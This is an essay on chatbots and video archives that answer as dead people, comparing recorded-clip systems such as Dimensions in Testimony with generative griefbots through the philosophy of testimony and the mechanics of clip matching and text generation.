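# AI systems that speak as real deceased people, and the integrity of testimony

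## What these systems are and what testimony requires

Conversational simulations of the dead are computer systems that answer questions as a particular person who has died. Some play back answers the person recorded while alive. Others compose new sentences in the person's manner, often in a copy of their voice. Families, museums, campaigners and companies use these systems. Listeners cannot always tell from a reply whether it was recorded or newly composed.

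Suppose a woman worked in a munitions factory as a girl, and after her death her grandson wants to know whether she was afraid there. He might have a tape of his aunt asking her that question. Or, if she spent a week answering several hundred questions on camera, he could put his own question to a program that plays the clip that seems to fit best, perhaps her reply to "What was the factory like?" Or a program that has processed her letters might write "I was terrified of the powder room, but I never told my mother" and speak the line in her voice. She never said that line, whether or not she felt that way and whether or not the factory had a powder room.

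The tape records her answer to the question he asked. The clip also records her own words, but the software matched them to a question that nobody asked her, and a bad match can mislead. The sentence about the powder room does not come from any recording of her.

### Three kinds of system

A recorded-answer archive responds to a question by playing a clip that the person recorded, and adds no new words. The best-known example is Dimensions in Testimony, which lets visitors question filmed survivors of the Holocaust and other atrocities. Private customers can buy similar products. StoryFile sells interactive video interviews filmed in advance, and the HereAfter app interviews its users so that relatives can later ask for their stories and hear the recordings.

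A griefbot, also called a deadbot or deathbot, is a chatbot or avatar that simulates a dead person for people who knew them. A posthumous persona addresses the public. For example, the Musée d'Orsay in Paris commissioned a chatbot of Vincent van Gogh, which a start-up built from his writings. The same simulation can serve both audiences. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, a student killed in the 2018 Parkland school shooting, first used a simulation of him in private to hear their son's voice again. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) recounts that the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it in public in 2025.

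These labels describe a system's purpose and audience, and they only roughly match whether it selects existing material or generates new material. The futurist Ray Kurzweil built a "Fredbot" to represent his dead father, Fred. It answers the family's questions only with exact quotations from what Fred left behind, such as letters. Morris and Brubaker (2024), in *Generative Ghosts*, count it as a griefbot, although it works like an archive. They reserve the term "generative ghost" for a system that can produce new content in character, such as the dead person's opinion of an event that happened after the funeral. They say such a system can also retrieve old material. It may therefore follow a real line from a letter with an invented one in the same voice.

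Language models and voice clones generate most of what these systems produce. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or part of a word, using patterns from its training text. To make it write like one person, a developer can train it further on that person's messages, or supply a description of the person and some writing samples along with the question. A voice clone is a speech model fitted to recordings of one person so that it can say any text in that voice, including text the person would have refused to read aloud. Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, who studies digital immortality at Cambridge, explains in Scientific American's *AI Offers Digital Immortality for Deceased Loved Ones* that an avatar's speech is only a prediction of how the person would react in a given context. The model can produce a plausible answer even when nothing the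 person wrote contains one.

### A short history

In 2016 the engineer Eugenia Kuyda made one of the first griefbots to attract wide attention by training a neural network on text messages from her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident. She released it to the public, and his friends and family had mixed feelings about it. Around the same time the journalist James Vlahos built a "Dadbot" to preserve his dying father's stories, and the project later grew into HereAfter. Project December, a website where users could make a chatbot of anyone, became famous in 2021 through Joshua Barbeau, who used it to talk with a simulation of his fiancée eight years after her death. OpenAI then cut off the site's access to its GPT-3 language model, citing concern about bots that mimic real people without their consent. According to Spitale and Germani, Project December came back with its own models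 and still invites customers to "simulate the dead" for a small fee. Commercial services multiplied after 2022. Chinese start-ups offered a moving, speaking avatar made from a photograph for as little as 20 yuan, about three dollars, while elaborate video avatars elsewhere cost thousands. Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026) describes a growing market, but *AI ghosts are a ‘tool of our age,’* (Beauchemin, 2026) reports a survey in which most of the Canadians questioned said they would not turn to such a chatbot after losing a partner. Griefbots can now also be made without a specialised service. For *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), Manning, Sullivan and colleagues made them for 16 bereaved people with the ordinary ChatGPT interface and GPT-4. A researcher pasted in each participant's short description of the dead person's character and way of talking,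 instructed the model how to respond, and relayed the replies after light editing.

That last method needs no letters or recordings. Apart from guesses, everything the simulated grandmother says about her life comes from what her grandchild typed in a few minutes earlier.

### Seven design choices

Morris and Brubaker sort generative ghosts along seven dimensions:

- who authorised it: the person it represents, or someone else, with or without that person's permission
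- when it went into use: during the person's life, perhaps to answer routine email, or only after the death
- whether it speaks as the dead person ("I", which they call reincarnation) or about them ("she", which they call representation)
- whether one version exists or several, for example one for a spouse and another for colleagues
- whether it stays fixed at the death or evolves, as a simulated child might "age"
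- whether it has a body, such as a robot or a mixed-reality avatar, or exists only as a chatbot
- whether it represents a human being or an animal, such as a family pet

They call the question of who authorised a ghost "provenance", a word archivists use for the traceable record of where a document came from and how it changed.

The list does not distinguish selecting from generating, because every system on it generates by definition. The choice of pronoun is a weak substitute for that distinction. A narrator who says "she" does not pretend to be the dead woman, but can still attribute present wishes to her. Manning and colleagues give two examples of the third-person mode. Somebody could check "Jenny's favorite flower was the tulip", but "Jenny wants you to know that she misses you" ascribes a present wish to someone who is dead. An evolving ghost raises a similar difficulty, because the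 more it absorbs after the death, the more it talks about things the person never knew.

### What makes a statement testimony

Philosophers use "testimony" for much more than evidence in court. A friend who mentions that the shop closes early has testified, in their sense. C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony: A Philosophical Study* (1992) did much to revive the subject, and Caraway (1994), in *Testimony*, a review of that book, sets out its two definitions. Formal testimony is evidence that a person offers so that others will accept a claim because that person says it. The witness must have the authority, competence or credentials to speak, must have a recognised status in the inquiry, and in English law must normally speak from first-hand knowledge. Everyday testimony drops the ceremony and the first-hand rule and keeps three conditions:

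1. The speaker's stating the claim is evidence for it, and the speaker offers it as evidence.
2. The speaker has the competence, authority or credentials to state the claim truly.
3. The statement bears on some unresolved question, and the speaker directs it to people who need evidence on the matter.

Critics think this asks too much. Caraway objects that a competent witness can have good grounds and still be wrong, so a speaker should only need to be in a position to make a justified claim. The philosopher Peter Graham goes further and holds, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, that a person testifies whenever they offer a statement as evidence that it is true, whether or not they are competent. A man who slept through the robbery but describes the robber would then be giving testimony, though it would be worthless. This looser definition still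 requires someone to offer the statement as evidence.

Jennifer Lackey's account of testimony is the most likely to include a griefbot's statements. She distinguishes what a speaker intends to convey from what a hearer reasonably takes an act of communication to convey, so a statement can be testimony for the hearer even if the speaker never intended it as such. A private diary can be testimony for its reader in this way, but the diarist did write it. It is hard to see how a mourner who knows that software composed a sentence could reasonably take it as the dead person's own communication.

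Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) argues that a speaker who tells someone something is explicitly assuming responsibility for its truth, and that this is what makes the utterance a reason to believe. Graham's review of Moran's later book *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives an example. If you watch a man walk to the fridge for another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in it. If he tells you there is, he has also freely taken responsibility for your belief, and you may complain to him if the fridge turns out to be empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that philosophers of this school distinguish assurance from evidence because assurance must be intentional, whereas a fingerprint is evidence that someone was in the room whether or not they meant to leave it.

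In the standard objection, your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. Your friend assured only you, yet Evelyn's belief seems just as well founded as yours, so the assurance seems to add nothing. On Graham's reading, Moran can reply that only the person addressed can complain, but anyone who knows that the speaker has risked a complaint has the same reason to think the speaker can back up what she said. Similarly, drivers can rely on speed limits that only the police may enforce.

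This reply matters a good deal for testimony from the dead, because almost everyone who listens to a recorded witness is an overhearer. The woman in the factory made herself answerable to her interviewer, decades before her grandson played the recording. If the reply works, he can still rely on her having done so. If it fails, assurance theorists have trouble with old letters and archived interviews as well as with chatbots, which would be more reason to doubt their theory than to doubt the letters.

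Graham himself doubts that all telling is assuring, because small children tell adults where their toys are without taking on responsibility in Moran's sense. He seems right, though the child at least knows where the toys are.

### Which conditions each system keeps

This literature yields four tests of a statement: whether the speaker was in a position to know, whether she chose the words, whether anyone can question her, and whether she is accountable for what she said. No single author gives exactly this list, and a statement can fail one test and still deserve belief.

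A recorded-answer archive meets most of the requirements of testimony. The woman was in the factory, chose her words, and stood by them in front of an interviewer who could have challenged her. No one can question her further after her death, but the same is true of someone who left a letter or a diary. The archive's weak point is matching questions to clips, because a recorded "No, never" is her testimony only as a reply to what the interviewer asked.

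With a griefbot, all four conditions are doubtful. The model was never in the factory, though it may have accurate letters to work from. Nobody chose the sentence about the powder room, since neither the grandson nor the company knew what the program would produce. The grandson can ask "Why didn't you tell your mother?" and get an answer at once, but the answer is another prediction and gives him no new information about her reasons. If the story turns out to be false, his grandmother owes him no explanation, because she made no claim. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) makes the general point that a language model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". The paper also predicts that training will preserve the general features of a practice more consistently than the identity of a source or its exact wording. A simulated grandmother would then have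 a convincing manner but be unreliable about who said what.

A living person can repair some of this. If the aunt writes the sentence and has a voice clone read it, she has chosen the words and can answer questions about them. But the testimony is then the aunt's, even though it is delivered in her mother's voice. If the grandmother had authorised the simulation before she died, she would be answerable for that decision, but hardly for a sentence she never saw.

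A posthumous persona has the same defects, and its audience is usually less able to notice them. The aunt may remember that the factory had no powder room, but a museum visitor has no memories of van Gogh to check against. The museum can vouch for the facts, but it is then giving its own testimony about van Gogh, as it does on a wall label, and he is still not the speaker.

Some philosophers would say that these concerns about the speaker are irrelevant. Testimonial reliabilists hold that a hearer's belief is justified if the processes that produced it are reliable, even if no one has given an assurance. On that view, a griefbot that was nearly always right about the grandmother's life could give her grandson good reason to believe it. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses a related argument that if an airport loudspeaker announcement is an assertion when an employee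 makes it, it should also be one when a computer does. The airport case is easier than the griefbot case because the airport takes responsibility for the gate number, and passengers who walk to the wrong gate find out within minutes. Nobody can find out whether a dead woman was afraid of a room unless she told someone or wrote it down, and in that case the record is the better source.

So reliabilism gives griefbots a modest role, as an index to papers that a reader can then open. Philosophers distinguish an informant, whose word we take, from a mere source of information, such as a thermometer. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people already treat AI systems as informants when asking them about facts. A system that says "I" in a grandmother's voice encourages that treatment more than most systems do.

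The remaining defence is that nobody is testifying because everyone is playing a game of make-believe. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* discusses Ruyant's proposal that chatbot outputs are props in such a game, which seems to describe fairly well what many mourners do when they type to a simulated parent. Ruyant also grants that generated text becomes something else once people appropriate it, for instance as an email or a news story. The line about the powder room is harmless inside the game, but not when the grandson reads it out at a memorial service as something his grandmother said.

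## Survivor archives that answer with recorded clips

Dimensions in Testimony began with Pinchas Gutter, who was born in Łódź in 1932 and lived through the Warsaw Ghetto and the Nazi camps. He had been telling audiences about it for well over a decade when the USC Shoah Foundation, an archive of genocide testimony at the University of Southern California, filmed him for a prototype in 2014. Engineers at the university's Institute for Creative Technologies wrote the software that chooses which clip to play. The foundation calls the result an "interactive biography" (*What is Dimensions in Testimony?*). By 2019 the foundation had filmed 21 Holocaust survivors (Boghani, 2019, *How Technology Helps Preserve the Testimony of Holocaust Survivors*), and more than a dozen museums now use the recordings (Gamber, 2025, *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs*). The engineers' published measurements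 all use Gutter's recordings.

### Filming the answers

A survivor answers about 1,000 questions over five days in front of more than 50 cameras, which produces 16 to 20 hours of footage. The cameras record many angles for three-dimensional displays that museums do not yet have. The filming is hard on the witness. Aaron Elster, who survived as a child in hiding with a Polish family, wore the same clothes every day and sat still under bright lights for hours. Sam Harris told an interviewer that he answered by putting himself back in the scene and kept having to change his sweat-soaked T-shirt.

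Choosing the questions for Gutter took months. According to Artstein, Leuski and colleagues' *How Many Utterances Are Needed to Support Time-Offset Interaction?* (2015), the exhibit curator Heather Maio drafted a list from 20 years of museum work, and historians, trauma specialists and museum staff extended it. Students at an event in New Jersey wrote another 746 questions on note cards. Gutter is not an actor and could not deliver prepared lines naturally, so he recorded every clip while talking to someone who was asking him questions. The interviewer was usually Stephen Smith, the foundation's director, who knew him well. Because friends leave things unsaid when they talk to each other, a stranger ran some sessions, and children ran others.

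The first five days of recording produced 1,420 clips, from a one-word "yes" to stories several minutes long. Before any software existed to choose among them, the team tested the clips with about 120 people, who talked to Gutter on a screen while hidden operators picked his replies. The clips directly addressed at least 58% of what people said to him. The team listed the gaps and brought him back for two more days. *New Dimensions in Testimony* (Traum, Jones and colleagues, 2015) reports that the expanded collection of more than 1,700 clips held an answer to 95% of visitors' questions.

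It was surprisingly difficult to film Gutter declining questions. The software needs a stock of lines like "please repeat that", and he did not produce enough of them unprompted. The interviewers asked him to repeat things, or told him not to answer directly and then asked him questions. He spoke all of these lines himself, but some were on instruction, and those are not evidence of what he knew.

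The crew also arranged for Gutter to look visitors in the eye. His interviewer sat to one side behind a curtain, and Gutter saw the interviewer's face in a mirror lined up with the central cameras, so he looked into the lens as he talked. Traum and colleagues joined the clips with a half-second dissolve rather than using animation to adjust his posture, clothes and even facial expression for a smoother transition. The dissolve lets viewers see where each answer ends and keeps every frame from the original interview. They also left in the long pauses where he gathered his thoughts.

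### From a question to a clip

In the prototype, the visitor holds down a button and asks a question, which a speech recogniser turns into text. *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Processing for Time-Offset Interaction* (Traum, Georgila and colleagues, 2015) compared several recognisers. Google's got only about 5% of words wrong, but it made mistakes with names. It transcribed "Where is Lodz" as "where is lunch", and Majdanek, the camp where Gutter's parents and sister were murdered, as "my dannic". A recogniser trained on the project's own questions handled such names better but got about 19% of words wrong overall.

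The matching software is older than the project. *NPCEditor* (Leuski and Traum, 2011) describes it as a tool for fictional characters such as virtual museum guides. The software treats questions and answers as two languages and learns to translate from one to the other. It does this rather than simply look for the visitor's words in the clips, because a good answer often shares few words with its question. Somebody who asks "How old are you?" may get a year of birth in reply.

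The system learns from sample questions that people have linked to the clips that answer them. By early 2015, Gutter's system had 6,947 questions and 9,425 links. Some links join an interviewer's question to the reply Gutter gave. But more than three quarters of the questions came from later testing, and for those an annotator decided which of his clips were suitable answers.

When a new question arrives, the software first compares it with every sample question. A sample gets a large weight if the visitor's words are likely to occur in it:

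weight of a sample question = the product, over the visitor's words, of each word's share in that sample

It then averages the linked answers, counting the heavily weighted ones most, to predict which words a good answer would contain:

predicted share of a word = Σ (weight × the word's share in the linked answer) ÷ Σ (weight)

Finally it measures how far each clip is from that prediction:

distance = Σ predicted share × log (predicted share ÷ the word's share in the clip)

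The first Σ sums over all linked pairs of question and answer, and the last over all words in the answer vocabulary. Each "share" also includes a little of the word's frequency in the whole collection, so that one unfamiliar word does not reduce a weight to zero. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when a clip has exactly the predicted mix of words. A clip's score is the negative of this distance, so the closest match scores highest. The calculation ignores word order and uses no information about Gutter's life beyond the words in the transcripts.

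The highest-scoring clip may still be a poor answer, so the software also needs a minimum score. It sets this threshold during training by balancing wrong clips against needless refusals. If no clip reaches the threshold, the visitor gets a fallback clip. The first time, Gutter asks the visitor to repeat the question. If the failures continue, he says he doesn't know, then says he can't answer, then suggests a topic, and on the fifth failure in a row he starts a story. Any successful match resets the sequence.

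If the best clip has played within the last four turns, the software plays the next-best clip above the threshold instead, to avoid repetition.

### An invented example

Suppose the grandmother who worked in a munitions factory had recorded only three clips. The words and numbers in this example are made up.

- Clip A: "I was fourteen." The interviewer had asked, "How old were you when you started?"
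- Clip B: "No, never." The interviewer had asked, "Did you ever tell your mother what went on there?"
- Clip C: "We filled shells, twelve hours a day, and the powder turned our hands yellow." The interviewer had asked, "What was the work like?"

The threshold is −2.0.

| Her grandson asks | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | What plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What work did you do?" | −3.4 | −4.1 | −0.9 | Clip C |
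| "Were you ever frightened there?" | −2.6 | −1.4 | −3.0 | Clip B |
| "Who owned the factory?" | −3.1 | −3.8 | −2.7 | A request to rephrase |

Clip C is a correct match. The system also correctly declines to answer the question about the owner, because she recorded nothing about him and even the closest clip does not meet the threshold. The question about fear shares "you", "ever" and "there" with the question about her mother, so clip B meets the threshold. The grandson hears his grandmother's recorded answer about her mother, "No, never", and it sounds like a denial that she was ever frightened.

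A threshold of −1.0 would have stopped clip B and still let clip C play. With 1,700 clips, no threshold separates bad answers from good ones this cleanly, so a stricter one also blocks good answers.

### How often the match is right

Traum and colleagues tested the matching on 400 questions, mostly from people outside the project. With Google's recogniser and a threshold that sent 20% of questions to a fallback clip, 16% of questions got a wrong clip and almost two thirds got a suitable one. When the fallback rate rose to 30%, wrong clips fell to 10 or 11% and suitable ones to just under 60%. At the 20% fallback rate, about one in five of the non-fallback clips was wrong.

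That figure probably overstates how well the software works. The raters accepted clips that addressed a question only indirectly or with irrelevant material mixed in. More importantly, the test left out every question for which Gutter had no suitable clip, so it didn't measure how the software handles the kind of question that caused the grandson's trouble.

In *Which Model Should We Use for a Real-World Conversational Dialogue System?*, Alavi, Leuski and Traum (2020) found that the old method put a right clip first 76% of the time when choosing among 1,444 clips, while a neural network did so about 12% of the time. Pal, Leuski and Traum (2022) improved on the old method in *Comparing Statistical Models for Retrieval based Question-answering Dialogue*. They used BERT, a neural network trained on a large amount of English text, to find the known question most similar to the visitor's, and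 played the clip linked to that question. On 995 new questions, this put a right answer first 93.57% of the time, compared with 90.75% for the old method. The network only compares questions and writes nothing, so the archive still adds no new words.

Adding data seems to have helped more than the new method did. The old method scored 72.5% with about 10,000 sample questions and 90.75% with nearly 30,000, many of which came from people talking to the exhibit. The two scores come from different test sets, so the comparison is rough.

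An accuracy score counts every wrong answer as one error, but some of the remaining errors are more misleading than others. In one example, Gutter is asked about his profession and replies that he had a very happy childhood, so any visitor can tell that something has gone wrong. Wrong short answers are harder to notice. Pal and colleagues list a case where someone asked whether he had an email address and the software chose "No", although the right answer was "Yes". In another, someone asked whether Donald Trump was a good president, and the software chose "Yes" when it should have declined, which made Gutter appear to endorse him. Gutter had said yes to a different question, but a visitor couldn't tell that from the clip. The best method made only three errors of this type, but two of the other BERT-based methods made 17 and 20.

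### What selecting real words does and does not guarantee

Anyone with access to the interview can check that the survivor spoke every sentence a visitor hears, because the software only selects recorded clips. A generated reply can't offer that assurance. Some institutions promise more. USC Libraries' *Voices of Survival Platform Launched with Illinois Holocaust Museum* introduces an online archive of five people: four Holocaust survivors, including Aaron Elster, and Kizito Kalima, who survived the genocide in Rwanda. The archive combines interviews made for Dimensions in Testimony with others made for a second university platform, and adds maps and timelines. Visitors ask questions, and language software finds a reply taken directly from a video interview. According to USC Libraries, this preserves the fidelity of the survivors' words and ensures "historical and biographical accuracy".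 It does preserve their words, but it doesn't ensure accuracy, since survivors can misremember a date like anyone else, and an accurate clip can still play after the wrong question.

The question can also change before it reaches the software. At the Illinois Holocaust Museum, guides relay audience questions and often reword them to get a better match. In one session that Traum and colleagues transcribed, somebody asked what Gutter did in the first years after his liberation. The guide asked what he did *immediately* after it, and the clip that played covered only the day the guards disappeared, when he found two horses and a wagon and drove them to Theresienstadt.

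Recorded answers can also go out of date. When a visitor to the prototype asked Gutter how old he was, he replied that he was born in 1932, that it was now 2014, and that the visitor could work it out. Later visitors can correct for the delay because he gave the year. Opinions about politics or forgiveness usually come without a date, and the clip stays the same even if the survivor later changes his mind. Old letters also preserve outdated opinions, but they are normally dated and don't appear to answer a question the reader has just asked.

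In another exchange from the same trial, a visitor asked, "Can you hear me OK?" and Gutter answered, "I can see you and I can hear you." That was presumably true when he said it in the studio, but it was false when the visitor heard it. Nobody is likely to be misled, but a faithful recording can become a false statement when played to a different listener.

The survivor is responsible for what he told his interviewer, but the annotators who linked the clip, the engineers who set the threshold and the museum that runs the exhibit are responsible for playing it in response to a visitor's question.

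### What visitors and pupils understand

The studies are small. In one, reported by Traum and colleagues, school groups questioned Gutter's recording and a living survivor. Students in Illinois did only one of these, while those in Los Angeles did both, in different orders, and answered the survey after the first. Of the 25 students surveyed after the recording, 72% felt they could connect with the survivor's story, against 57% of the 28 surveyed after a live meeting. The live survivor did better at holding attention, by 100% to 80%. The students met different survivors, and the researchers warn that the figures do not establish a meaningful difference. A few students waved hello and goodbye to the screen, but they knew it was a recording. In the discussion afterwards, one remarked that the recorded survivor sometimes answered a different question from the one asked, and another had started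 asking less specific questions to suit the system.

*Preserving Conversations with Contemporary Holocaust Witnesses* (Kolb and Kranzlmüller, 2021) reports a test in Munich in which 46 people aged 13 to 63 questioned a German-language archive of the survivor Abba Naor. A separate project had built the archive on similar lines. The participants judged that 63% of the replies fitted their questions, below the project's target of 90%. Seven in ten perceived Naor's emotions, and 41% agreed that it felt like talking to a real human being, while about 20% disagreed.

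The people in that 41% were reporting a feeling, not showing confusion, since they were wearing 3-D glasses and had just had the system explained to them. Shoshana Buchholz-Miller, a vice president of the Illinois museum, goes further and says that visitors "really think they're talking to this person", but the questions Gamber heard in Los Angeles suggest otherwise. Gamber watched 20 people question a recording of Renée Firestone, an Auschwitz survivor. They asked how much she weighed at liberation and whether she knew of rapes during the Holocaust, questions that Gamber thinks good manners would probably have ruled out face to face. People who thought she was answering live would surely have been more careful.

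None of these researchers report asking visitors whether they thought the survivor was live, or whether they thought a computer had composed the answers. The second misunderstanding is now more likely because so many visitors will have used a chatbot, and the names used for the recordings add to the confusion. Gamber calls them "survivor AIs" while explaining that they generate nothing. CBS News' *Holocaust survivor Aaron Elster still telling his story in death* (2026) credits a "hologram", eight years after he died. A visitor who assumes that software wrote Elster's sentences would discount real testimony as invention, and someone who wanted to deny the testimony could exploit that. Nobody seems to have measured how common this assumption is.

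### Objections to the staged conversation

Scholars of survivor interviews emphasize the interviewer's role. Gamber quotes Dori Laub's remark that testimonies "are not monologues", because the witness is talking to somebody. Gamber also quotes Geoffrey Hartman's phrase for the joint work of witness and interviewer, "testimonial alliance". Henry Greenspan and a colleague describe the careful order of an interviewer's questions as a form of protection that invites a fuller account. In the exhibit, a stranger with about ten minutes and no plan takes the interviewer's place.

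Gamber asked Firestone's recording more than a hundred questions over fifteen hours, and found that they had followed no chronological order. Gamber had to ask several questions about each relative to learn what had happened to the family. A visitor who doesn't ask about a sister will probably leave without learning that Firestone's sister Klara was murdered after medical experiments. Even a visitor who does ask may phrase the question in a way the recording can't answer. It could not respond when one question combined Klara's absence with who else had supported Firestone in the camps.

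Gamber still defends the format because visitors have to work out what they want to know. Heather Maio made a similar case to the Jewish Journal, saying that asking "your own question" and hearing a reply in the survivor's words is completely different from watching a film. A chronological interview would be a better source for a historian, but a bored fourteen-year-old may well learn more from the exhibit. The school study was too small to show this.

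The makers have also answered the charge that an algorithm is speaking for the witness. In March of the Living's *The virtual Holocaust survivor*, David Traum says the responses are "in a way" both Gutter's and the technology's, since Gutter supplied everything that is said and the software decides which recording to play. Stephen Smith prefers to call the system a voice-activated search engine. That describes the mechanism well but not the experience, because a search engine lists its results and lets the user judge them, while the exhibit plays one result, delivered by a man who seems to look straight at the person who asked.

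Traum's answer is more candid, but he adds that when Gutter seems to address a somewhat different question, "the response itself is still his". That is fair for the story about the horses but not for the "Yes" about Donald Trump, because the meaning of a yes depends entirely on the question. An early exhibit at the Nixon presidential library avoided much of this problem by having visitors pick from a list of about 280 set questions, which made the conversation duller but left far less to go wrong.

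The survivors had their own reasons for accepting the format. Harris told an interviewer that he took part so that people a hundred years from now could ask him something, "and by gosh, I give the answer". If the system plays a clip that doesn't fit the question, it defeats his purpose as well as the visitor's. Some of the Munich participants opposed regular use of such archives, saying that audiences would blame the real man, not the system, for an unsatisfactory answer.

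Kolb and Kranzlmüller acknowledge the appeal of synthesising replies to common questions that Naor never answered on film. They decided against it, partly because artificial people tend to look uncanny and partly because even convincing replies could damage the credibility of the whole testimony. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025) treats synthesis as a more serious possibility and describes training a model to predict how a particular survivor would respond. Talking to such a model could come closer than any recording to meeting the person. Museums would have most use for it on questions the survivor never answered, but they would have no recordings to check those replies against.

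## How a system produces new words in a dead person's voice

A system has to compose a reply to any question the dead person never answered. Its makers gather material the person left behind, use it to steer a language model, and pass the model's text to a voice clone and sometimes an animated face. Any stage can introduce invented content, but most of it comes from the language model.

### Gathering the material

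*Who are you?* (2026), by Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, describes one of the most fully documented recent chatbots built to imitate a real person. It copies the paper's lead author, who is alive. He collected 434,085 messages sent on six platforms between 2013 and 2024. He had written fewer than two in five of them, and the rest came from the people he was talking to. He also took a 120-question personality test, described his writing habits, and spent an hour writing a 2,400-word autobiography.

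A dead woman may have left messages, but she can't take the test or write the autobiography. Her relatives could take the test on her behalf, but the result would describe her as they saw her. If her grandson misremembers which of her sisters emigrated and puts that in the file, the griefbot will repeat his mistake as her memory.

Commercial services use whatever the family has. According to Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital 'ghosts' of the dead?*, the companies Silicon Intelligence and Super Brain draw on snippets of text, photos, audio and video. Manning and colleagues, by contrast, had only a mourner's short description to work from. A session could still open with a question about a grandparent's time at college, and the model had to make up the details unless the mourner had described the college.

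### Steering the model

The simplest method is a persona prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the conversation starts. The prompt, which can be a paragraph long, identifies the person to imitate and lists facts, traits and habits of speech. Wellyanto and colleagues' version included the autobiography and an instruction not to make up facts that nobody could check.

A large archive would make the prompt slow and expensive, so many systems add retrieval, a search that runs before each reply. Software cuts the archive into short passages and turns each one into a list of numbers, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the current conversation and looks for the closest passages, often by this measure:

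similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the list for the conversation, p is the list for a passage, and the dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated lists score about 0. Wellyanto and colleagues' system added the 50 closest passages to each prompt, and these passages made up about 25,000 of the prompt's 31,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Each call to the model cost 3.9 cents.

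Up to this point, retrieval resembles a recorded-answer archive because both select words the person actually used. The model then generates new text based on those words, and the listener hears only the new text.

Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the model itself. The developer shows it many real exchanges, each cut off just before the person's reply, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real reply more probable. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) did this for 12 living people with a small open model, for less than five dollars in computing. With 500 examples, 25.4% of conversations passed as the real person, against 25.0% for the best system that relied on prompting. The paper concludes that 500 examples were enough to beat prompting, but these figures are closer to a tie. With 4,000 examples, 35% of conversations passed.

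Different methods reproduce different aspects of a person. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several simulations of one volunteer from about ten years of his private messages. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, and retrieval helped most with opinions. When asked what films and shows he liked, the fine-tuned version named mysteries and science fiction, while a version with retrieval named action and fantasy, citing *The Lord of the Rings*. A third version, which combined the methods, named science fiction "like Interstellar". One man could like all of these, but a family with only one version would hear a single answer that sounded like him.

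Scores improved with up to about eight years of message history, then levelled off and dipped slightly, perhaps because the person had changed a good deal since writing the oldest messages.

### Adding a voice and a face

The speech model behind a voice clone is trained on many speakers to turn text into speech, and recordings of the dead person supply the pitch, timbre and accent. The script doesn't specify how the person would have said each line, so the model also determines the pauses and stress. A line such as "I never told my mother" can sound proud or ashamed, and a listener will probably take the tone as evidence of what the person felt.

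The amount of source material used to animate a dead person's face varies widely. The cheap Chinese avatars start from a single photograph, so the software has to make up how the person moved their mouth and whether they smiled as they talked. Spitale and Germani describe how the technology company SenseTime used voice and video recordings of its founder, Tang Xiao'ou, to make a digital copy of him that gave a speech months after his death. Better recordings make the delivery more faithful, but not the words. A clone uses the same voice to read a line from the person's diary and a line the model has just made up.

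### Why the model invents

At each step, a language model gives every word it knows a probability:

P(next word | persona prompt, retrieved passages, conversation, reply so far)

The vertical bar means "given". The program picks a word, adds it to the reply and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of the words picked at each step.

Suppose the reply so far is "What I really hated was the". The file on the woman from the munitions factory includes a letter complaining about her foreman, so the model gives "foreman" a probability of 0.7. For a different woman, whose file doesn't mention anything she hated, the model might give "noise" 0.7, because people who describe factories often complain about the noise. (These numbers are made up.) The program receives the same number whether it is based on a letter or a stereotype, and the formula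 has no term for whether the woman ever said so. Her letters, like everything else the model has learned, affect the reply only by making some words more likely.

Developers can control how adventurous the choice of words is through a setting called temperature, T:

P(word) = exp(score of word ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(score ÷ T)

The sum runs over all the words the model knows. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the few most likely words, so the same question tends to get the same answer. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.85, which leaves room for variety. Lowering the temperature makes a griefbot more consistent, but if its most likely answer is made up, the family will tend to hear the same made-up answer each time.

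Fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem either. It makes the model more likely to produce her real sentences, but also similar sentences that she never said. The purpose of fine-tuning is to get these new sentences, since an archive would be a better way to repeat the real ones.

First-person mode probably makes invented answers more likely. A real grandmother knows whether she was afraid at work, so she would be unlikely to say "I have no information about that." The better the model imitates her, the less likely it is to indicate that the file doesn't cover the question.

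### A file of forty facts

Suppose her grandson writes a persona file of 40 facts. Fact 7 is that she started at the factory at fourteen, and fact 12 is that she lived two streets from its gate. None of the facts is about fear. As before, the probabilities are invented.

| He asks | What the file has | The reply | Probability of the key word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How old were you when you started?" | Fact 7 | "I was fourteen." | 0.98 for "fourteen" |
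| "How did you get to work?" | Fact 12, which suggests an answer | "I walked, dear. It was only two streets." | 0.85 for "walked" |
| "Were you ever frightened there?" | Nothing | "I was terrified of the powder room, but I never told my mother." | 0.90 for a word meaning "afraid" |

The age is correct if the grandson gave it correctly. The walk is a sensible inference, though she may have ridden on the back of her brother's bicycle. A relative making the same guess would say "I suppose she walked", but the system leaves out "I suppose" when it speaks as her. There is also no record in the file of her calling anyone "dear".

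The last reply makes three claims that have no basis in the file: that she was afraid, that the factory had a powder room, and that she kept her fear from her mother. It still scores higher than the sensible inference, because fear is common in accounts of dangerous work. A rule that blocked every key word scoring below 0.88 would remove the inference about the walk but keep the unsupported claim about her terror.

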